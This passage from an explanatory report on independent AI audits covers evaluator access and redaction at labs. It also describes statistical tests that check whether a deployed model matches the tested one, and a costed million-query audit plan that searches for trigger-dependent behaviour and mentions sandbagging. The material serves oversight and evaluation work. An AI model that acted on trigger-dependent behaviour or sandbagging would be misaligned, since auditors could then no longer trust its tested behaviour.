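| METR at Anthropic | any non-public information | whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether it mattered to the findings |
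| Apollo at OpenAI | confidential evidence, and statements by employees that OpenAI won't formally confirm | how the gaps limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | which access it requested, and what OpenAI refused |

METR says OpenAI never used its legal right to change the conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still warns readers not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

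Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but the power to redact can be nearly as important. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

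An auditor with an ordinary account can publish the prompts, replies and scoring rules, and anyone can repeat the test for a few dollars. A failure found through text is therefore much harder to dispute than one the auditor can only describe, so an auditor who finds a failure through internal access has good reason to look for a text-only demonstration of it.

Auditors can also negotiate when they publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, but the contract should set a deadline, or the company could delay publication indefinitely.

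### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

An auditor with special access may be testing an early version, or one without filters, while customers use something else. The one-token test by Chauvin and colleagues can detect a difference if both endpoints return token probabilities. With text alone, the auditor can use a permutation test, a standard way of checking whether two sets of results differ by more than chance:

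1. Send the same short prompt 100 times to each endpoint, with the same settings. For example, ask for a random animal.
2. Count a word chosen in advance. Suppose one endpoint answers "otter" 50 times and the other 25 times.
3. Mix the 200 replies together, deal them at random into two groups of 100, and record the difference in the number of otters.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and see how often the random groups differ by at least 25.

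In this example, about 5 of the 10,000 shuffles would do so, which makes it very unlikely that the endpoints behave identically. An auditor who tries 20 prompts gets 20 chances of a false alarm, so each prompt should meet a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% instead of 5%. The whole check takes 4,000 queries. A different system prompt or filter could also cause a difference, so finding one doesn't prove that the weights differ.

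Passing the test proves less than failing it, because two versions that differ only on rare prompts will name the same animals. The company could also serve a special version to accounts it knows belong to auditors, so the comparison queries should come from an ordinary customer account.

An evaluator on the company's premises can run a stricter check by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two sets of weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. The hash doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters, so the behavioural test is still worth running.

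### A plan for a million queries

Suppose an auditor with an ordinary account can send a million queries to a chatbot that also works as an agent and answers 100 million requests a day. The auditor looks for dangerous medical advice, bias in loan decisions, harmful actions that nobody requested, and behaviour that depends on a trigger. The auditor doesn't test for sandbagging, because text replies would provide little evidence about it.

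| Search | Queries | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300,000 | different realistic requests, each sent once |
| Guided search for dangerous advice | 250,000 | a model rewrites the prompts that score highest |
| Loan decisions | 200,000 | ten comparisons, with 10,000 requests per name |
| Agent scenarios | 150,000 | 7,500 conversations of 20 turns |
| Possible triggers | 50,000 | 10,000 dates, phrases and system prompts, each tried with five requests |
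| Checks and repeats | 50,000 | two identity checks, two repeated loan comparisons, 2,000 spare |

The random sample gets the largest share of queries because any estimate of failure rates will depend on it. The guided search starts with topics where an earlier version failed. Each loan comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap in approval rates. With ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there's a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the plan reserves enough queries to repeat two comparisons.

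A program can count the loan decisions, but the other searches need a judge. For the random sample, a second model judges every reply three times, and a person reads any reply it flags at least twice. The judge described earlier wrongly flags 1% of good replies and repeats half of those mistakes every time it judges the same reply, so the person will have to read about 1,500 good replies, which takes about 50 hours at two minutes each. Before starting, the auditor should also run the judge on 100 confirmed failures to see how many it misses.

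At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, the costs are roughly as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replies from the target | $13,500 |
| The judge | $5,600 |
| Models that rewrite prompts and play the user | $4,500 |
| Total | $23,600 |

A budget stated only in queries would therefore leave out over 40% of the computing bill, as well as the reviewer's time.

The auditor then asks the company for more access. The requests below start with those that are probably easiest to grant.

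| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| A summary of what kinds of requests users send | to make the random sample resemble real use |
| The company's own test results | to avoid repeating searches it has already run |
| The model without its filters | to learn whether the model or a filter stops a failure |
| Prefill and raw continuation | to look for hidden behaviours and leaked triggers |
| Token probabilities for supplied text | to rank prompts that all get the same refusal |
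| Fine-tuning | to test for sandbagging, which the main plan leaves out |
| Gradients, on the company's premises | to search further on requests the model always refuses |

In each request for access, the auditor names a test that requires it, which makes a refusal easy to report. Transluce plans to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An auditor with no special agreement can do the same.

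Suppose the random sample turns up no dangerous medical advice, and the judge caught 90 of the 100 known failures. The rule of three gives a limit of one in 100,000, which rises to 1.1 in 100,000 to allow for the failures that the judge misses. The finding could read:

> Between 1 and 14 March, the auditors sent 300,000 different requests to the public version of the model and found no dangerous medical advice. If users send a similar mix of requests, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, the auditors are 95% confident that fewer than 1.1 in 100,000 replies contain such advice. At 100 million requests a day, that limit would allow up to about 1,100 dangerous replies a day. The result does not cover people who deliberately try to cause failures, behaviour that needs an unknown trigger, or later versions of the model. The auditors asked for access to token probabilities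 and fine-tuning, and the company declined both.

If the guided search finds dangerous advice, the auditor should report it directly below this statement, along with any prompts that are safe to publish. Nobody should then call the audit clean, even though the random sample would still support the same limit on how often ordinary users see the failure.
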